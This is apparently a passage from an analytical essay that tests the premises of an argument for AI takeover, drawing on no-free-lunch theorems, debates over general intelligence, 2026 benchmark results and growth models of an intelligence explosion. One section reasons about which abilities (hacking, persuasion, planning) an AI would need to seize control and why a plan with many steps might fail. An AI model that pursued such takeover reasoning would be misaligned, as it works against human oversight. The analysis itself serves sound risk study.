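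For example, suppose a learner knows whether berries A and B are edible and must guess whether berry C is. Each berry is either edible or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. A pattern-following learner guesses that C is like A and B if those two are alike, and that C is edible if they differ. A contrarian learner always guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C (unseen) | Pattern-follower's guess | Contrarian's guess |
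|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| yes | no | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | no | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| no | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | no | yes | no, wrong | yes, right |
| no | no | no | no, right | yes, wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight worlds, and no other rule would do better or worse. Whatever the answers for A and B, exactly two worlds fit them, one in which C is edible and one in which it isn't, and any guess about C is right in one of the two.

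In Wolpert and Macready's version, an algorithm looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by testing points one at a time, without repeating any. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates their result that if all possible functions are equally likely, any two algorithms have the same chance of finding any given sequence of values. A method that heads downhill therefore does no better on average than one that heads uphill.

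The tie comes from treating all eight worlds as equally likely. If related berries instead tend to resemble one another, "all edible" and "none edible" might each have a probability of 30 percent, with the other six worlds sharing the remaining 40 percent equally. The pattern-follower would then be right about 73 percent of the time and the contrarian about 27 percent. Strictly, the tie requires only that C is equally likely to be edible or not whatever the answers for A and B, but then knowing about A and B doesn't help the learner predict C. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite critics who describe the equal-probability assumption as the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible.

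Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. They report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition, though they also show that algorithms can still perform equally well under some unequal probabilities.

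Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world, but he warns that pointing this out doesn't justify any particular algorithm, since a world could have regularities that favour the contrarian. A learner needs built-in assumptions that suit the world it is in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker result that requires no assumption about probabilities: every rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. This rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't settle how much of the actual world a single learner can cover.

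Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems may share a great deal of structure. They measure the regularity of data by K, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which Legg and Hutter's formula also uses. Random data almost never have a short program, and at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets shrink considerably. The researchers also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained vision networks on them, to test whether assumptions that suit one field carry over to others. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove useful limits on their errors on new cases. They trained a new network for each table, so the result supports a general method of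 learning more than a single system that is good at everything. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each kind of problem needs its own kind of learner.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly answered LeCun the same month. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines.

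They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said humans are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's test of what a system could learn in principle is too easy. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop that tried every possible program would pass, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. LeCun's test is too hard, since nothing finite can do well on every possible problem. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is better evidence, because people designed it with limited time and memory, and evolution can't have selected anyone for aircraft engineering. LeCun could answer that engineering draws on older abilities, such as planning and handling objects, but he would then be conceding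 that specialised abilities can be useful far beyond their original purpose. People can also do more with tools. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay sympathetic to LeCun's side, grants that humans with computers, or in organisations, are closer to general intelligence than individuals are. A person who plays chess badly can write a program that plays it well, and an AI system could make up for its weaknesses in a similar way.

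LeCun and Hassabis disagree mostly about the word "general" and about when AGI will arrive. LeCun rejects the word, but in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would eventually match human intelligence in all domains. That amounts to accepting premise 1, that AGI is possible. He also rejects predictions that AGI is a year or two away, and thinks language models alone will not lead to it. Hassabis is more optimistic about timing, but according to Fortune (2026), in January 2026 he gave AGI an even chance within the decade and did not expect it from models built exactly like those of the day.

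### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors developed his objection into a proposal to replace AGI as the field's goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, begin by sorting existing definitions. Some require a system to do tasks straight away and others require only that it can learn them. They also differ in scope, from literally everything to the economically important part of what humans do. A useful definition, Goldfeder and colleagues argue, has to describe something feasible, be consistent, and allow people to measure progress. They find that popular definitions fail in one of these ways:

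- Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because it covers every computable environment, and a system with finite resources cannot be strong in all of them.
- Definitions that take humans as the model are inconsistent. An example is matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They promise generality but describe the abilities of one specialised species.
- OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is not measurable, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

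A weakness in the feasibility complaint is that Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum, so a finite system can score higher or lower without being strong everywhere. As for consistency, "general" doesn't ordinarily mean "universal"; a general hospital doesn't treat every conceivable disease. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about words. They reply that words matter in setting the goal of a whole field, because the belief that humans are general has led people to aim at imitating humans. That is a good reason for engineers to choose a different target, but "matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks" can be a meaningful target even if it is parochial.

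Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect it to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world responds to actions, and from many specialised parts rather than one uniform network. They argue that a system that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them.

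On the other side, Goldblum and colleagues point out that general-purpose neural networks have steadily replaced systems built for one domain, such as programs that relied on hand-designed features of images. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this trend but say it concerns how much developers need to know about proteins, and that a system still gains from working only on proteins. They also appeal to biology, where animals adapted to many conditions are seldom the best in any one of them. The comparison with machines is weak, as *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues more broadly about the trade-offs in evolved brains. An animal can't grow a second brain for a second task, but a company can run a protein model and a laundry model on separate chips, with a third program to send each job to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues would count that as specialisation,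 but the whole system would still do both jobs.

None of this supports doubts that AI could take over. SAI is in one respect a more demanding standard than AGI, since it requires the potential to beat humans at every human task, including AI research, persuasion and military planning. If SAI is achievable, the takeover argument can start from SAI instead of AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues also do not define "useful", and learning speed is harder to measure than they suggest. A system may learn languages in an hour and plumbing in a year, so giving it one overall speed means deciding how much each skill counts.

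### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such decision must be arbitrary. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they stress that there are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weigh them. They therefore see no principled way to place all minds on a single scale of intelligence.

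Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in housework, while another scores 5 and 6. If the subjects count equally, the first system averages 6 and the second 5.5. If housework counts double, the first averages 5 and the second about 5.7. Neither weighting is wrong. A clear ranking is still possible when one system is better at everything, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. Their objection applies when each system is better at some things and worse at others, and they expect AI to keep having such a mix of strengths and weaknesses.

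Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people in some respects without ever having been like an ordinary person overall. They expect AI to be strange mainly because its architecture and history differ from ours. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, whereas critics have taken such failures as proof that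 the classifier understands nothing. Humans also make visual errors, such as falling for optical illusions.

Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities correlate across models by testing many of them on many kinds of task. If the correlations were strong, combining the results into a single score would lose little information, even if the exact weight given to each task were arbitrary.

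### Which takeover arguments need a single scale

The comparison with other species at the start of the takeover argument does rely on a scale. Saying that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to mice puts all three on one line and compares the distances. The simplest picture of an intelligence explosion, a curve of intelligence rising more and more steeply, also relies on a scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless intelligences can be put in a linear order.

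The explosion argument can work without that picture. Chalmers stated his proportionality thesis in terms of intelligence in general, but he also gave a version that needs only one capacity that helps to create systems with more of the same capacity. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, and people can measure parts of it, for example by how much computing power a new method saves. This version needs the extra assumption that better AI research also improves the other abilities that matter for control. Nobody can take that for granted if intelligence is as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think.

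Schneider cautions that anyone waiting for a humanlike AI could be caught off guard, because a system might acquire dangerous abilities while still making mistakes that a child would not. The reassuring argument that people would get a warning also depends on a single scale of intelligence, on which AI must pass through a recognisably human level before becoming superhuman.

The claim that an AI could gain control depends on it having enough of certain abilities, perhaps hacking, persuasion and planning, not on any overall ranking of intelligence. Being bad at other tasks would not make such a system harmless. Conquerors have not needed to be good at everything either, and an AI could pay people or use other programs to do what it could not. Gradual disempowerment requires even less, since people may hand over each function to whichever system does that job well enough. LeCun doubts takeover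 for a different reason. The Decoder quotes him as saying that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things", which is an objection to premise 4.

Uneven abilities could still make a takeover harder. A plan with many necessary steps fails if any step fails, however well the system performs the others. If a plan needed ten skills and the system had a 90 percent chance of succeeding with each, independently of the others, the plan would succeed about 35 percent of the time. Human opponents would also look for the system's weaknesses, much as researchers look for pictures that fool a classifier. A system that outperformed people on average could therefore lose, while one with a lower average could win if the plan did not depend on the skills it was weak in.

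## What tests of AI systems show about breadth of ability

The abilities of current AI systems are about as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics but misread simple pictures that most people read correctly. Premise 1 requires a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so it matters how many kinds of task such a model can do and whether the tasks it fails have something in common.

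### Puzzles built against memorisation

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that a model could not pass by having seen similar questions in training. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids showing a pattern before and after the rule is applied. The solver then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Solving the puzzles requires only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scores systems on puzzles it has not published.

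*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent. ARC Prize announced a new AI record of 39 percent in June 2024. Training models on more text had done little to raise scores. They climbed when developers had models reason at length before answering. By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored 98.5 percent.

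ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two members of the public solved each one without training. ARC Prize holds a yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2 with strict limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each action will do, and plan. People can solve all the games. At launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent, and The Decoder reported that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. The gap closed within months. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with some that Faisal reports.

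| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

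The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that runs a model and controls what it can see and keep. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The difference is large enough that TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes much of the result to the software. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

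The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter score seems more relevant to what machines can do, because a person would also play badly after forgetting the reasoning behind every earlier move. A stronger objection is that a company could train a model on the 25 games ARC Prize has published and on thousands of imitations. The scores show that models can learn an unfamiliar game, but perhaps only if it resembles games they were trained on.

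### Easy questions, asked many times

Google researchers took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) and looked for questions that are easy for people. They wrote questions that at least one leading model of spring 2026 got wrong. They kept a question only if at least three of four people answered its original wording correctly. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The final test has 544 questions in 136 sets, each with an original question and three close variants.

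Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19 percent.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8 percent accuracy on single tries would give it only about a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly on all sixteen tries. It did so on 92 percent of questions, because it tends to get a question either right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

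People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly without calculators or other aids. The best models did better on single tries, even though the researchers had picked questions that suited people and that earlier models had gotten wrong. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are. Someone who was right 91 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but there is no evidence here that people are more consistent than the best models.

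People and models make different kinds of mistakes. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy, were among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 categories of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Those answers support the criticism that models recite their training data, but they are a small share of the errors.

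### Research problems in physics

A test of research ability needs problems whose answers are not yet public. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one within about a day, while an expert from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. Every answer is a number or short list of numbers that is hard to guess.

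One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and requires the answer for four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them near points where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

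GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 right for under $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, got 27. The researchers first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. They ran each model only once, so small differences in score mean little.

Without web access, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This memorisation makes the models more useful to physicists, but it weakens the result as evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because some of the performance comes from training on an enormous amount of text. Memorisation can't fully explain the result, because the final answers were new.

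Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result by known methods. They point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a worthwhile question and found a version of it that can be answered. In their experience, models are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems they propose dwell on details that physicists find dull. As of October 2026, AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues say their comments about taste rest on experience and conversation, and they make no forecast from them.

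### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have gone further in mathematics. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems had known answers, so the result did not show that AI could do research. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians who had thought the models too error-prone then began to try them. When Epoch AI, a research group, later asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could solve, he offered an Olympiad gold medal as a good baseline.

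AI systems soon surpassed that baseline. One later result was a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the proof to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then scoring badly on ARC's puzzle games.

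In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

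Famous successes are a poor guide to a system's success rate, because companies choose which ones to announce. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems that each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that month that 1 to 5 percent of attempts had worked, and noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems on a fixed list.

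Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using a list that somebody compiled for other reasons. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, used several such lists but called the measure crude. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) gives the most striking count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and it is hard to explain the jump without AI. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

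### The argument that proofs would stay hard to find

Two years earlier, the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, had argued that AI would not radically change how hard it is to settle open questions. In outline, they reasoned as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The theory of computation measures how hard this is, by classifying the general problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from accepted axioms.
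3. No algorithm can solve that problem for every statement.
4. So finding proofs is inherently difficult, for machines as much as for people.

Dean and Naibo examined three open questions that computers had already settled. They argued that in each case the computer had used brute force, generating candidates and testing them. The results also had a simple logical form, in which a statement is true exactly when some finite object exists that a computer can check. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" has this form, because one example would prove it. Dean and Naibo expected the same of any AI results that were then foreseeable.

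The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about every whole number, so it does not have that form. Checking cases could refute it but never prove it. Dean and Naibo had named the hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as typical open questions. Their expectation about the kind of result AI could produce was therefore wrong within two years.

A defender could answer that a proof is a finite object that a computer can check, and that thousands of agents trying ideas for days amounts to generating and testing. But mathematicians also try ideas until one works, so calling this brute force would not distinguish machines from people. The agents must also have had some sense of which ideas were promising, because there are far too many possible proofs to search blindly.

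The third step is a theorem and remains true, but the second step is weak. A theorem about every possible statement is little evidence about the ones mathematicians care about. Guerzhoy made a similar argument about human behaviour and arbitrary data. Most of the problems in djbinder's top 100 are still open, and some may be beyond any machine, but the argument gives no way to tell which.

### Weak points

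Visual perception is the best-measured weakness. It accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. More reasoning hardly helps, because a model that has misread a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its consistency score fell from 98 to 55 percent on mathematical questions but only from 70 to 67 percent on visual ones. The weakness is shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had a consistency score of 31 percent on visual questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62 percent two months later.

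Learning on the job is harder to measure. A new employee improves over months, but developers normally leave a model's network unchanged once people are using it, so anything the model learns from its work has to go into notes or a stored history. OpenAI found in July that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and condensing long histories, tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3. With these changes, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 contest's prize for best paper by giving a model a full record of what it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code. Better memory evidently helps a great deal within a game, but no game in ARC-AGI-3 lasts for months, so the scores don't show whether notes can replace the experience a person builds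 up in a profession.

Whether an AI system matches humans in sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given amount of experience, depends on which experience is counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Within a game, then, it learns faster than most people, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Counting only actions in the game leaves out that training, so the count cannot show whether a model meets ARC Prize's standard for AGI, which is to learn as efficiently as humans do.

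Some much smaller systems learn from very little data. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, which has no prior training and learns from each puzzle alone. It solved 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a network with 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 36 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. A system can therefore solve puzzles of this kind without being trained on text from the internet. However, these two systems only solve such puzzles, and no system in the tests described here combines wide ability with a need for little data.

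A system can take all of these tests without moving anything, so they measure almost no physical skill. The best recent measurement of physical skill is the crash record of Waymo's cars, but Waymo built that system only for driving, so the record isn't evidence that any machine has a broad range of physical skills.

### Two readings of the results

One interpretation is that general ability is arriving unevenly. The best evidence is that the same system, GPT-6 Astra, learned ARC's games, answered 97 percent of the easy questions on a single try and solved nearly all of the physics problems. Goldfeder and colleagues expected specialised systems to do best, and one may still do best at any given task, but these tasks didn't each need a separate model. The weaknesses have also tended to shrink after researchers measured them.

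The other reading is that tests measure performance on well-defined tasks and miss what makes intelligence general. All the tests above have a right answer or a clear way to win, and so does an open conjecture once it is stated. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete also come largely from software, where success is often easy to check. Much human work, such as choosing a research question or handling a quarrel between colleagues, has no answer key. The organisers of ARC seem to agree in part, since Faisal reports that they are building ARC-AGI-4 around an "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas as well as known ones.

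The first reading fits the evidence so far better. If models were only recalling their training data, they should have failed at unpublished physics problems, unseen games and unproved conjectures, and they did not. The second reading is right that success on tasks with checkable answers need not carry over to other tasks. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can mark its attempts, which is a specific reason to expect slower progress elsewhere. But "well-defined" now covers much more than it used to. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a well-defined task in 1859, and people still thought it required deep originality.

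Several sceptical predictions have failed. AI has proved major theorems that are not of the simple logical form Dean and Naibo described. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail renewed tests built on withheld material, but this did not hold for ARC's games. By September 2026, it was clear that the scores below 1 percent in March did not reflect a lasting gap.

Other predictions remain open. LeCun's view that language models alone will not lead to AGI is hard to test because developers now add memory, tools and long training by trial and error to these models. Dreyfus doubted that AI could master skills that depend on having a body, and this has been only lightly tested, mostly with self-driving cars. No benchmark in this section measures whether a model can pick a problem that turns out years later to have been worth solving.

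## Models of an intelligence explosion

An AI that can do AI research might only somewhat speed up a field where thousands of people already work, or it might start a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Premise 2 of the takeover argument, that AGI leads to superintelligence, is much easier to defend in the second case. Philosophers have argued for that case, and economists have used growth models to work out what it would require.

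### Chalmers's argument in detail

Chalmers argued separately for each of his three steps. For the first, human-level AI, he reasoned partly that a brain could be emulated and partly that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster.

The second step, to AI more intelligent than any human, depends on how people build the first system. Chalmers argued that they will probably use an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, since a better copy is still only as intelligent as the original brain. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this step looks more plausible now than in 2010.

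In the third step, each machine builds a more intelligent one. Suppose the first machine to surpass all humans is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, and each machine after it is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that built it. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to keep the increase at 10 percent in every generation.

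Chalmers also discusses a separate argument about speed, which he quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers they design, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

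His evidence for the proportionality thesis is slight. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and both seem right. The first is that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that skill at design is different from intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

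Chalmers considered diminishing returns a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thought an explosion was more likely to be stopped because people or machines were unwilling to continue. People might ban the research, or a machine might be intelligent enough to see that building its successor was not in its own interest. He also conceded that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will fail for some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. Growth models avoid this problem by tracking a quantity with natural units.

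### The standard growth model

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that AI has improved partly because developers have used more computing power and partly because better software gets more out of the same computing power. If software efficiency (S) doubles, a developer can reach the same level of ability with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

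The usual model of how S grows adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among workers. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. At 0.75 they make about 1.7 times as much, because some of them duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent, unless more researchers join.

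With human researchers, then, companies have to keep hiring to keep growth steady. Now suppose AI systems can do everything the researchers do. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. With S in place of L, the growth rate is proportional to

S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on whether r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

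| Doubling of S | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 5th | 6.0 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| First ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would take about 6.3 times as long as the first, so S would become infinite in a little over six years. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and growth keeps slowing but never stops.

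No real software can become infinitely efficient. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better use of the chip can at most double its speed. Experiments also take time to run, however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the model leaves out this delay, so in it an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once. The case of r = 1.5 therefore describes a period of acceleration that ends when some limit outside the equation takes effect. Premise 2 depends on how far S has risen by then.

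A value below 1 can still allow dramatic change. Suppose S is doubling every year when AI takes over the research, and the switch multiplies research labour by 100. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, the growth rate of S would jump tenfold, then decline to its old level over about five years. By then S would have risen 10,000-fold, compared with about 36-fold on the old trend.

### Estimates of r

If software improves at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research input. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large, and the full range of estimates included values below 1.

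They also measured input more directly, using OpenAI's computing power and staff from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software grew about threefold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the input, which is roughly its share of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

Neither measure of input is good. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research. Academic input has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that it was constant.

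A more basic problem is that the model treats progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers. As Ho and Whitfill note, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little. People who expect an explosion mostly expect the researchers to become more intelligent too, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one highly intelligent researcher. Accounting for greater intelligence could raise or lower the effective value of r.

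### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If they run out of it, more thinking may not help much. Economists describe such situations with a production function, which gives the effective research effort F that results from combining computing power for experiments, K, with labour, L:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

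Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes, like two brands of fuel, when σ is above 1, and complements, like cars and drivers, when it is below 1.

With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K and L both start at 1, so does F. If K stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises F to 1.82, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. In this model, a company with unlimited perfect AI researchers would make progress only twice as fast as before.

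Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software can still explode if the amount of computing power stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the one from the simple model, λ > β.
- If σ is exactly 1, it is (1−γ)λ > β, so the weight on computing power reduces the effect of extra labour.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

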